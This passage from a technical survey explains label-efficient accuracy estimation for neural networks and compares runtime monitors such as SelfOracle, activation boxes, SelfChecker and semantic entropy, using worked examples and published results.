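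This saving depends on confidence being informative. Li and colleagues divided the inputs into the most confident 80 per cent, the next 10 per cent and the least confident 10 per cent, and gave these groups 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the labels. For three ordinary MNIST networks, the variance of the resulting estimates was between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of simple random sampling. The number of labels needed is proportional to this variance.

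They then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, such as 8 and 0, so that the networks learned to confuse them. The variance was now 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling. If confidence had carried no information, dividing the labels among the groups in this way would have given a factor of 3.25 ($0.8^2/0.2 + 0.1^2/0.4 + 0.1^2/0.4$). For the networks that most needed testing, the method therefore did about as badly as it would have with random groups.

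Li and colleagues' preferred method uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which they expect to remain informative when confidence does not. It divides each neuron's output range into 20 sections and looks for a small sample whose outputs are distributed over the sections in the same way as those of the whole collection. The program starts with 30 random inputs, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's distribution closest to that of the whole collection. The estimate is the plain accuracy on the final sample.

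In 16 experiments with digits, road pictures and ImageNet photographs, the variance was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of random sampling, so the method needed about half as many labels. It also worked for the networks with swapped labels.

A newer comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, is less favourable to Li and colleagues' method. It tested 15 ways of selecting inputs, using 50 to 200 labels, in 30 settings that covered images, film reviews and Android apps. Some settings mixed ordinary inputs with corrupted or adversarial ones. Li and colleagues' method was off by an average of 5.08 points, compared with 1.87 for random selection. Testers therefore cannot count on the saving of one half.

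### Finding failures or estimating their rate

Developers who want to repair a network have a different aim. They want the labels they pay for to reveal as many failures as possible. DeepGini, a standard method for this, ranks inputs by how evenly the network spreads its probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over the categories:

$$\text{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^2$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first.

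In Zhang and colleagues' 22 classification settings, with an average of 125 labels, DeepGini found 59 failures on average and random selection found about 16. But the failure rate among the inputs DeepGini selects is a very poor estimate of the overall rate. One MNIST network failed on 1.3 per cent of the test set but on about 41 per cent of the images DeepGini chose. Across the 22 settings, accuracy on DeepGini's selection differed from the true accuracy by about 36 points, compared with 1.97 points for random selection.

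A tester can correct for this if every input had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance for input $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the network fails on it and 0 otherwise. For a sample $S$ from a collection of $N$ inputs, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are uncertain. The tester labels 50 of these and 50 of the other 900, and finds 20 failures among the uncertain inputs and one among the rest. The uncorrected failure rate is 21 per cent. The corrected estimate counts each failure among the uncertain inputs as 2 and the failure among the rest as 18, which gives 58 failures in 1,000, or 5.8 per cent.

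The correction removes the bias, but the estimate can still vary a lot by chance. If the tester had found no failures among the 50 confident inputs, the estimate would have been 4.0 per cent, and with two failures it would have been 7.6 per cent. Weighting also cannot correct a sample that contains only the highest-scoring inputs, because the others had no chance of being selected.

Active testing applies the same idea step by step. The tester uses the results so far to choose which input to label next, and corrects for the changing chances of selection. DeepEST works this way. It did badly in Zhang and colleagues' study, with an average error of 22.68 points in classification, but their figures suggest that they left out the correction. For the MNIST network above, about 28 per cent of the inputs DeepEST selected were failures. That is 26.5 points above the true rate, which nearly matches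 the reported error of 26.35 points.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) did apply corrections in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. They compared 13 selection strategies on 17 language models that developers had trained to classify program code, repeating each selection 30 times. The table gives their results with 200 labels on one task, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Every strategy in the table except random sampling used the gap between the model's two highest probabilities to guide selection.

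| Strategy | Typical error in estimated accuracy (points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5 | 41 |
| KCenterHT | 2.2 | 42 |
| DeepEST | 4.9 | 77 |
| RHC-Sampling | 11.1 | 92 |

RHC-Sampling favours inputs with a high risk score. KCenterHT divides the inputs into groups that cover the whole range of scores and samples at random within each group. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the strategies that found the most failures gave the worst accuracy estimates, even with corrections. Only KCenterHT and a similar strategy reliably estimated accuracy better than random sampling on all three tasks, and they found hardly more failures than random sampling did.

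A tester looking for failures also has to decide when to stop labelling. *AdaStop* (2026) derives a stopping rule. If a label costs $c$ and finding a failure is worth $v$, the tester should stop when the failure rate among recently labelled inputs drops below $c/v$. If a label costs £1 and a failure is worth £20, the threshold is 5 per cent. In experiments on three image datasets, stopping early saved 70 to 91 per cent of the labelling budget and still found 65 to 84 per cent of the failures, a good trade-off for a developer who wants examples to learn from.

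### Correcting an automatic judge with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human labels with automatic judgements of every output. The judge can be a language model, a second classifier or a set of rules. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the judge flags output $i$ as wrong. People label a random sample of $n$ of the $N$ inputs, and the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j)$$

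The first average is the share of outputs in the whole collection that the judge flags as failures. The second is the difference between the judge's failure rate and the rate people find, both measured on the labelled sample. If the judge flags 18 per cent of all outputs, and its rate on the labelled sample is 8 points too high, the estimate is 10 per cent. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of the same collection.

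The number of labels this method saves depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a system fails on 10 per cent of inputs and the judge is right 90 per cent of the time on both correct and wrong outputs. For a margin of 2 points, the tester needs about 900 labels with the formula, slightly more than the 864 needed with people alone. The judge's mistakes are as frequent as the failures, so correcting for them adds about as much variation as its judgements remove. Multiplying each $g$ by a constant smaller than 1 solves this problem, and with the best constant, here about 0.49, the tester needs about 530 labels. A judge that is right 98 per cent of the time would reduce the number to about 190, even without the constant.

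The few hundred human labels replace the assumptions that the label-free methods rely on. Testers have to collect new labels when the kind of input changes, because the judge may then make different mistakes.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

All these calculations treat the recorded label as the correct answer. Suppose a network fails on 1 per cent of inputs and its mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes. On a dataset with 3.3 per cent wrong labels, the average estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, it would appear to fail on a little over 4 per cent. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around this figure but wouldn't bring the figure closer to 1 per cent.

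Wrong labels can also cause a benchmark to rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a test set has 100 images, 5 of them mislabelled. Model A classifies all 5 of those correctly, along with 90 of the other 95, so it is right 95 times but matches the recorded label only 90 times. Model B has learned some of the same labelling mistakes. It repeats the wrong label for 3 of the 5 mislabelled images and is right about the other 2, and it is right about 91 of the remaining 95. B is therefore right 93 times but matches the recorded label 94 times, so the benchmark ranks it above A even though A is right more often.

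This may be uncommon among well-known models, since correcting the labels of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the models' ranking. The risk is greater when two models perform similarly or when a dataset has more wrong labels.

Testers often deal with wrong labels by rechecking the apparent failures. This removes false alarms, but it can only lower the measured failure rate, because it misses inputs for which the network's output and the label are wrong in the same way. To find those, testers also have to recheck a random sample of the outputs that matched their labels.

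## Runtime monitors: how they flag doubtful outputs without labels

Engineers use runtime monitors to check each output while the network is in use, because a failure rate does not identify which outputs are wrong. A monitor looks for signs that tend to accompany errors, such as an input unlike the training data or an unusual pattern of values inside the network.

### Accepting or flagging an output

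A monitor is a function

$$M\big(x,\, h(x),\, f(x)\big) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{flag}\}$$

where $x$ is the input, $h(x)$ stands for the values inside the network, and $f(x)$ is the output, here including the probabilities behind it. Many monitors use only one or two of the three. Neither the recorded label $y$ nor the correct answer $O(x)$ appears in the function. Most monitors calculate a score and flag the output if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The rest of the system then has to respond, for example by returning control to a driver or sending a scan to a doctor.

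A monitor checks individual outputs while a model is in use, on whatever inputs arrive, whereas a test checks the model before use on inputs that a tester has chosen. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that monitoring removes the need to predict which inputs will occur, which is the hard part of writing representative tests. But the inputs that arrive during use have no labels, so the monitor needs a surrogate, a measurable quantity that tends to change when the network performs worse.

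An ideal test oracle has the correct label for each input, so it can reject the output "machine" for a picture of a bird. A runtime monitor, which works without labels, might flag the same output because the picture is unusually dark, but it would then also flag the correct output for an equally dark picture.

Drift detection instead checks whether a stream of inputs has changed over time. If the share of foggy pictures rises from 5 to 40 per cent, a drift detector should report it, even if the network classifies most of them correctly. A monitor should flag a single strange picture among a million, even though that picture hardly affects the stream.

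In ordinary software, a monitor can often read the relevant facts directly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain that this is impossible for a network that detects pedestrians, because nothing in the system records whether a pedestrian is really there. Engineers can instead check the output against another sensor, the laws of physics or the outputs for earlier frames. These checks work for any vision software, but with a neural network, engineers can also examine how it arrived at the output.

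These checks must be fast. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between frames if its camera network processes ten frames a second. If an error takes a second to detect, the car travels about 14 metres before the monitor flags it.

### Confidence and uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier produces one number $z_i$ for each category. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

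$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest monitor flags an output if the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.9. It needs almost no extra computation, since the network has already calculated the probabilities. However, training teaches a network to give the right category a high probability on familiar images, but not to give low probabilities on unfamiliar ones.

Cheng and his co-authors demonstrated this by giving 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network returned a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. Wrong outputs on familiar kinds of image can have equally high probabilities. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) reports that 63 per cent of the wrong outputs from a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 had a probability above 0.8.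 A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted all of these.

Temperature scaling makes such probabilities easier to tell apart by dividing every $z_i$ by a constant $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax. Suppose a network with three categories produces (12, 0, 0) for one input and (6, 0, 0) for another. Ordinary softmax gives the first category a probability above 0.99 in both cases. With $T = 3$, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.79, and a threshold of 0.9 separates them. Cheng and colleagues report that $T = 3$ and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing while maintaining performance on the digits.

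ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, adds a second step that works like an adversarial attack in reverse. It changes the input slightly to raise the highest predicted probability. This is meant to raise the probability more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

Other monitors measure how much the output varies for the same input. Dropout sampling, the uncertainty signal in Attaoui and Pastore's search, runs the network several times, with different neurons switched off each time. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Suppose five runs of a steering network return 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 degrees for one picture, and 2, −6, 9, 1 and 8 degrees for another. The average is 2.8 degrees for both, but the standard deviation is about 0.7 degrees for the first and 5.4 for the second. A monitor that limits the standard deviation to 2 degrees flags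 only the second picture.

These methods multiply the computing needed for each input. They also have the same weakness as differential testing, because runs that share a mistake will agree on it.

### SelfOracle: pictures that are hard to reconstruct

A reconstruction monitor judges how familiar the input is. SelfOracle does this for self-driving cars. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set it up as follows:

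1. Record pictures from the car's cameras during normal driving. They collected about 125,000 from three tracks in a simulator.
2. Train an autoencoder, such as a VAE, to rebuild these pictures.
3. Calculate the reconstruction error $e$ for each training picture, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt colour values.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a standard curve for quantities that are always positive and occasionally large.
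5. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$ and set the threshold $\theta$ so that a share $\epsilon$ of the fitted distribution lies above it:

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \epsilon)$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve, and $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the limit on an adversarial perturbation. In one of their examples, the fitted distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives a threshold of about 0.056, and a rate of 1 per cent gives about 0.065.

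While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the errors of the most recent frames and flags the situation if the average exceeds $\theta$. Averaging prevents one odd frame from setting off an alarm. Nobody has to specify the right steering angle, but the method assumes that the recorded driving was normal and that unfamiliar scenes are dangerous.

To test it, the researchers ran 72 simulations with three steering networks, adding rain, snow, fog and darkness. They counted a success if the monitor raised an alarm in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows the results for their variational autoencoder and for their own version of an earlier method, DeepRoad, which compares features of each picture with those of the training pictures.

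| Monitor | Chosen false-alarm rate (%) | Crashes and road departures predicted (%) | False alarms in changed conditions (%) | False alarms in normal conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 5 | 77.0 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| SelfOracle | 1 | 55.9 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepRoad | 5 | 32.7 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

In normal conditions, the false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit, so the Gamma distribution worked as intended. (The paper's introduction gives a rate of 1 per cent, which matches neither setting.) In rain or fog, the rate was much higher, because many scenes looked unfamiliar but the car handled them safely.

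*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) repeats the main criticism of SelfOracle, that its only connection with the steering network is the shared training data. If one network drives well in rain and another leaves the road, SelfOracle gives the same warning for the same picture. The simulations fit this criticism. The Chauffeur network had 121 predictable crashes or road departures, compared with 196 and 209 for the other two networks. When Chauffeur drove, only one alarm in five came before such an event, while for the others it was about one in three. ThirdEye, a later monitor, therefore uses information from inside the steering network.

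### Outside the Box: activations beyond the training range

Activation monitors compare the values inside the network with those recorded on training data. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use the simplest possible summary of these values, which is their range:

1. Choose one or more layers near the output, where inputs of the same category tend to produce similar values.
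2. Run the network on labelled training data and keep only the inputs it classifies correctly.
3. For each category, collect the lists of neuron outputs at the chosen layer.
4. Record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Together, these ranges form a box.
5. In use, take the category that the network returns and check whether the new input's values lie inside that category's box. Accept the output if they do and flag it if they don't.

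Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three training inputs of one category produce the activations (0.2, 1.0), (0.4, 1.3) and (0.3, 0.9). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first neuron and from 0.9 to 1.3 for the second. If the network assigns this category to a new input with activations (0.35, 1.6), the monitor flags it, because 1.6 is outside the second range. If the activations are (0.35, 1.1), the monitor accepts the output even if the classification is wrong, because it checks only whether each value is within the range recorded from the training inputs.

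A single box can also enclose a lot of empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with five points. Three form a group, with a first value of 0.1 or 0.2 and a second value between 0.5 and 1.0. The other two are at (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3). One box around all five would accept (0.8, 0.9), which is far from every point. Separate boxes around the two groups cover an eighth of the single box's area. Both teams therefore group the activations of each category with a clustering algorithm and draw one box per group.

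Even a tight box treats each neuron separately. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a high value of one with a low value of the other is suspicious, but each value can still be within its neuron's range. The Mahalanobis distance, which also serves as a coverage criterion, accounts for such relationships.

To test the boxes, Henzinger and his co-authors trained networks on some categories in a dataset and then gave them images from all the categories. A digit network that has only learned 0 to 4 must be wrong about a 7, so flagging the 7 is always right. They did this with digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. When the network had learned only a few categories, a softmax threshold did poorly and the boxes detected novel images better. The check took less than a millisecond per image.

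Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor accept more novel images. For a network trained on five of the ten digits, enlarging them by 9 per cent removed all false alarms on the test set. More complex shapes did not justify their extra computing time. "Octagons", which also limit combinations of two neurons, took 121 seconds on a digit test set, while boxes at four layers took about 2 seconds, found more novel images and gave fewer false alarms.

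An earlier activation monitor by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka records only whether each neuron is on or off. Suppose the training data produced two patterns in a layer with four neurons, 1010 and 1100. A new input with the pattern 1110 differs from each by one neuron. A strict monitor flags the network's output as doubtful, while one that tolerates a single difference accepts it. Coverage-guided fuzzers use similar signals to find test inputs that cause unfamiliar activity inside the network, and they keep those inputs for further testing.

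To catch more errors inside the original "good" boxes, Wu and colleagues draw a second set of "bad" boxes around the activations of inputs that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an output if the new activations lie only in a good box, returns "uncertain" if they lie in both a good and a bad box, and otherwise rejects it. In the two-neuron example, suppose the network had wrongly assigned the same category to training inputs with activations (0.3, 1.05) and (0.5, 1.2). The bad box would then include (0.35, 1.1), and the monitor would return "uncertain" instead of accepting the output. If the two sets of boxes overlap a great deal even when they are small, the network does not separate its right and wrong decisions well at that layer, and no monitor of this kind can separate them well either.

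### SelfChecker and Dissector: inner layers against the final output

A self-checking monitor tests whether the network's inner layers support its final output. Xiao and his co-authors built SelfChecker on earlier research by Kaya and colleagues, who had found that a network can reach the right category at an inner layer and then lose it before the end. SelfChecker works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training data. For each layer and each category, estimate how densely the activations are distributed, by placing a small bell curve at each training point and adding the curves together.
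2. For a new input, find the category with the highest density at each layer. This is the category that the layer's activations resemble most.
3. Compare these categories with the network's final output, using only certain layers. The researchers choose the layers for each output category in advance, by trying out combinations on labelled validation data.
4. If at least half of the chosen layers point to a different category, prepare an alarm.
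5. Work out which other category the layers favour. If it turns out to be the network's own output after all, cancel the alarm.

In one SelfChecker example, a network with three inner layers classified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The activations at the three layers most resembled those for 1, 6 and 6, in that order. Two of the three layers don't match the output, so SelfChecker would flag it and suggest 6 instead. For a handwritten 3 that the network classified correctly, the closest matches were 3, 3 and 2, so the output stands.

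*DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a monitor that tracks how the network's confidence changes from layer to layer. It uses small additional classifiers trained on the activations of several inner layers. For an input that the network can handle, confidence in the final category should grow, for instance from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9. A sequence such as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 suggests that the input is beyond the network's abilities. The monitor separated inputs within the network's abilities from those beyond them with an average area under the curve of 0.89, where random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The check added 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input.

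Xiao and colleagues compared monitors from three of the four families on ordinary test images, using ten combinations of network and dataset that covered digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, the monitor from the confidence family, is a second network trained to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true category. The table shows averages over the ten combinations.

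| Monitor | Family | Wrong outputs flagged (%) | Correct outputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | Self-checking | 60.6 | 2.0 |
| Dissector | Self-checking | 60.1 | 7.7 |
| ConfidNet | Confidence | 54.3 | 4.0 |
| SelfOracle | Reconstruction | 10.7 | 5.3 |

SelfOracle did little better than flagging images at random, which would have caught 5.3 per cent of the errors at the same false-alarm rate. Xiao and his co-authors attribute this to its design for video, where successive frames change little. A simpler and perhaps more important reason is that most wrong outputs on a standard test set involve images much like the training images, which an autoencoder rebuilds easily. SelfOracle was built to detect new driving conditions, which the comparison mostly does not test.

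SelfChecker caught as many errors as Dissector with about a quarter of the false alarms, but it still accepted four in ten wrong outputs. The share of errors it caught ranged from 42 per cent for one clothing classifier to 84 per cent for one CIFAR-100 network. It took about 35 milliseconds per image, much longer than the times reported for Dissector and the boxes.

On driving data from the SelfOracle study, SelfChecker caught 99.0 per cent of anomalous steering outputs for one network and 93.4 per cent for another, compared with 76.9 and 81.2 per cent for SelfOracle. SelfChecker's false alarm rate was slightly higher for the first network (9.4 against 7.3 per cent) and about equal for the second. These results support the idea that a monitor benefits from access to the network it checks, even in the setting for which SelfOracle was designed.

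### Repeating the results

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tested whether other people could reproduce such results by running the code. They obtained similar results for SelfChecker. On a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 test images, it flagged 1,251 of the errors (64.0 per cent) and 3.0 per cent of the correct outputs, compared with 61.9 and 2.0 per cent in the original study. The published package included only this network and dataset, so the other nine combinations remain unconfirmed.

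The researchers had more trouble with DeepInfer, a monitor for tabular data such as loan applications. It works backwards through the network's weights to derive conditions an input should meet for the output to be trusted. They could reproduce only some of the published results, and the original program could not process images.

Their counts also show that a monitor's alarms can differ greatly from a network's actual errors. One credit-scoring network misclassified 2 of 200 applicants, but DeepInfer flagged 152 of its outputs, so at least 150 of those alarms were false. A network that predicts diabetes misclassified 54 of 153 patients, and DeepInfer flagged none of them.

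DeepInfer nevertheless did best overall when Pinconschi and colleagues adapted it to images and compared it with SelfChecker and Prophecy on the same data. Prophecy, which learns rules about neuron values from inputs that the network got right and wrong, was the only one of the three that handled both images and tables without changes. SelfChecker used the most computing resources. The tools had different strengths, so an engineer choosing a monitor would do well to try several on their own network instead of relying on published averages.

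### Factual errors in language models

A language model can state a falsehood in fluent, probable words, and it can express the same fact in many ways. The probability of one exact sentence is therefore a poor measure of confidence in what the sentence means. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to factual errors in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, measures variation in meaning instead:

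1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Calculate the share $p_c$ of answers in each group $c$, and from these the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

4. Flag the answer if $H$ is above a threshold.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. If six answers say Canberra, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten say Canberra in different wordings, they form one group and the entropy is 0. A monitor that compared exact wordings would treat these as ten different answers and get the highest possible entropy, about 2.30.

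Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and his co-authors report an average area under the curve of 0.79 for separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping by meaning. The method targets errors that change from one attempt to the next, so if the model says Sydney all ten times, the entropy is again 0 and the monitor accepts the wrong answer.

Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and others proposed later in 2024, avoid most of this extra computing. They are small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal values while it produces a single answer. They are trained on entropy calculated from repeated answers, so nobody has to mark any answer as true or false. But a probe that predicts semantic entropy well will also accept mistakes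 that the model makes consistently.

Newer detectors learn from larger parts of the model's internal activity. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning*, by ffabffrasca, describes a series of detectors designed for activations, attention (the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others) and next-word probabilities. One of them, ACT-ViT, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, processes activations from across the model together. If such a detector's training examples include consistent errors that someone has marked as false, it could in principle learn to flag the repeated "Sydney" that semantic entropy misses.

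## Where monitors still depend on labels, and how they compare with testing

A runtime monitor can accept or flag outputs without labelled inputs. But developers use labelled data to build many monitors and set some of their thresholds, and nobody can measure how many errors a monitor catches without knowing which outputs were wrong.

### Labels used to build a monitor

Henzinger and colleagues build their activation boxes only from labelled training inputs that the network classified correctly. They note that excluding misclassified inputs is not crucial for detecting new categories, although doing so reduced the number of cases the monitor missed in their experiments.

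Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this choice. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Even these few images matter because a box must enclose every point, so one outlier can enlarge it a lot. Across 54 test scenarios, boxes built from all the training data caught an average of 75 per cent of the network's errors, compared with 77 per cent for boxes built only from correctly classified images. About 68 per cent of alarms were real in both cases.

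This filter depends on correct labels. Suppose a training photograph of a crane (the bird) is labeled "machine", and the network has learned to answer "machine". The program treats this as a correct classification and extends the "machine" box to include it. Henzinger and his co-authors prove that their monitor accepts the network's prediction for every input used to build it, so it will accept this error. The larger box may also let similar errors through.

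Some monitors need no labels at this stage. SelfOracle learns from unlabelled recordings of driving, though someone has to decide that the driving was normal.

### Labels used to set the threshold

SelfOracle's threshold also needs no labels, because it follows from a chosen false-alarm rate. But researchers commonly set a monitor's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs, which requires knowing which outputs are correct.

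Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared four sets of labelled data for choosing a monitor's threshold. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four monitors, and tested each combination against nine threats, such as images from unknown categories, blur and adversarial attacks. One set contained only ordinary test images. The other three added examples of the threat the monitor would face, of the eight other threats, or of all nine.

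Thresholds worked best when they were set using ordinary images and examples of the threat the monitor would later face. But engineers who know about a threat in advance would usually train the network on it, and monitors are mainly meant for threats that nobody expected. When the threat was unknown, adding examples of the eight other threats did not help, and it worsened the results on one of the two main measures. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of very different threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong outputs, which makes it harder to find a good threshold.

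The definition of a good threshold matters too. In 116 of 864 experiments, choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real, produced a monitor that rejected everything. If 80 per cent of the outputs in the tuning data are wrong, rejecting all of them gives an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1, so such a monitor can score very well in tuning but perform badly on data in which most outputs are right.

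### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many studies test whether a monitor flags unfamiliar inputs, which is different from testing whether it flags wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = O(x)\}$$

Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging every input outside this set. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging every input that does not come from the same distribution as the training data. Perfect monitors of the two kinds would disagree in two cases:

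| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Both accept | Only the error monitor flags it |
| Unfamiliar input | Only the unfamiliarity monitor flags it | Both flag it |

The scope depends on the network, so two networks trained on the same images have different scopes. A network's scope is well defined wherever a correct answer exists, but the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is vague. In one example, brightening CIFAR-10 images lowered a network's accuracy by about 13 per cent, but it still classified more than 80 per cent of them correctly, so it is unclear whether these images should count as unfamiliar.

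To measure how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect unfamiliarity monitor, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. They paired three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar sets each and used two networks, which gave the 54 scenarios. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images came from new categories, so the network was bound to be wrong about every one of them. The perfect monitor still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most of those 18 scenarios. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or adversarial, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct outputs.

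The share of errors a monitor misses depends heavily on the mixture of images. Suppose a network correctly classifies 93 per cent of familiar images, and a test contains 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new categories. The network makes 10,700 errors, and a monitor that perfectly detects unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of them, or 93 per cent. If only 100 images come from new categories, the network makes 800 errors and the same monitor catches 100, or 12.5 per cent. A monitor can therefore catch most errors in a study with many unfamiliar images but few in a system that rarely receives them.

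Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors both ways and got different rankings. The activation boxes caught the largest share of the network's errors, but this advantage did not appear in tests of unfamiliarity. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes the related problem that four separate research fields study failure detection, each with its own measures and baselines.

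Real monitors may not be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that common methods measure uncertainty, or distance between activations, instead of unfamiliarity. A blurred picture of a known animal can make a network uncertain, while an unknown animal can produce activations close to those of a known one. They find that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

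*TERMon* (2026) presents a hardware monitor for small devices and tests it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor flagged 13.6 per cent of pictures of house numbers, and a reference detector flagged only 4.9 per cent. Either rate is too low to protect against a single strange input. TERMon's monitor could still make a lasting change noticeable, because 100 house numbers would set off about 14 alarms, compared with about one for 100 familiar images.

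### Unfamiliarity as a warning

Unfamiliarity could still be a good reason for caution. A pilot who enters thick fog may hand over to another system without waiting for proof that the runway detector has failed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin and Delmas, defend a version of this view in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They argue that different monitors deal with different threats and that engineers should combine them.

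One study tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the specified limits. The second compared four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The third used activation boxes. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 ordinary test images. In the table, the first two columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

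| Monitor | Wrong outputs flagged (%) | Correct outputs flagged (%) | Alarms that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Activation boxes | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24 |

If images had been flagged at random, about 20 per cent of alarms would have been real, so the monitor of image properties was hardly better than chance on ordinary images. The three monitors complemented one another, since together they caught nearly half of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected almost a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this reduces availability too much for a safety-critical system.

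The case for rejecting unfamiliar images is stronger when the images are corrupted. The network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images with the heaviest random noise. The monitor of image properties rejected every one of these images, so most of its alarms were right, while the activation boxes caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71 per cent of images, but the monitor of image properties rejected about 95 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues consider such caution acceptable because these conditions are rare. Whether it is acceptable also depends on what happens after an alarm. A pilot can take over and land manually, but a car that stops on a motorway whenever it is foggy creates a new danger.

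### Monitizer and the effect of tuning

The kind of unfamiliar data can matter as much as the choice of monitor. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that tunes and compares 19 published monitors. The table shows how well three of them separated ordinary MNIST digits from four kinds of unfamiliar image, measured by the area under the curve. MDS uses the Mahalanobis distance, and GradNorm uses the network's gradients.

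| Monitor | Random noise | Higher contrast | Inverted colours | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| MDS | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise but among the worst on inverted colours, where it rated almost every altered digit as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

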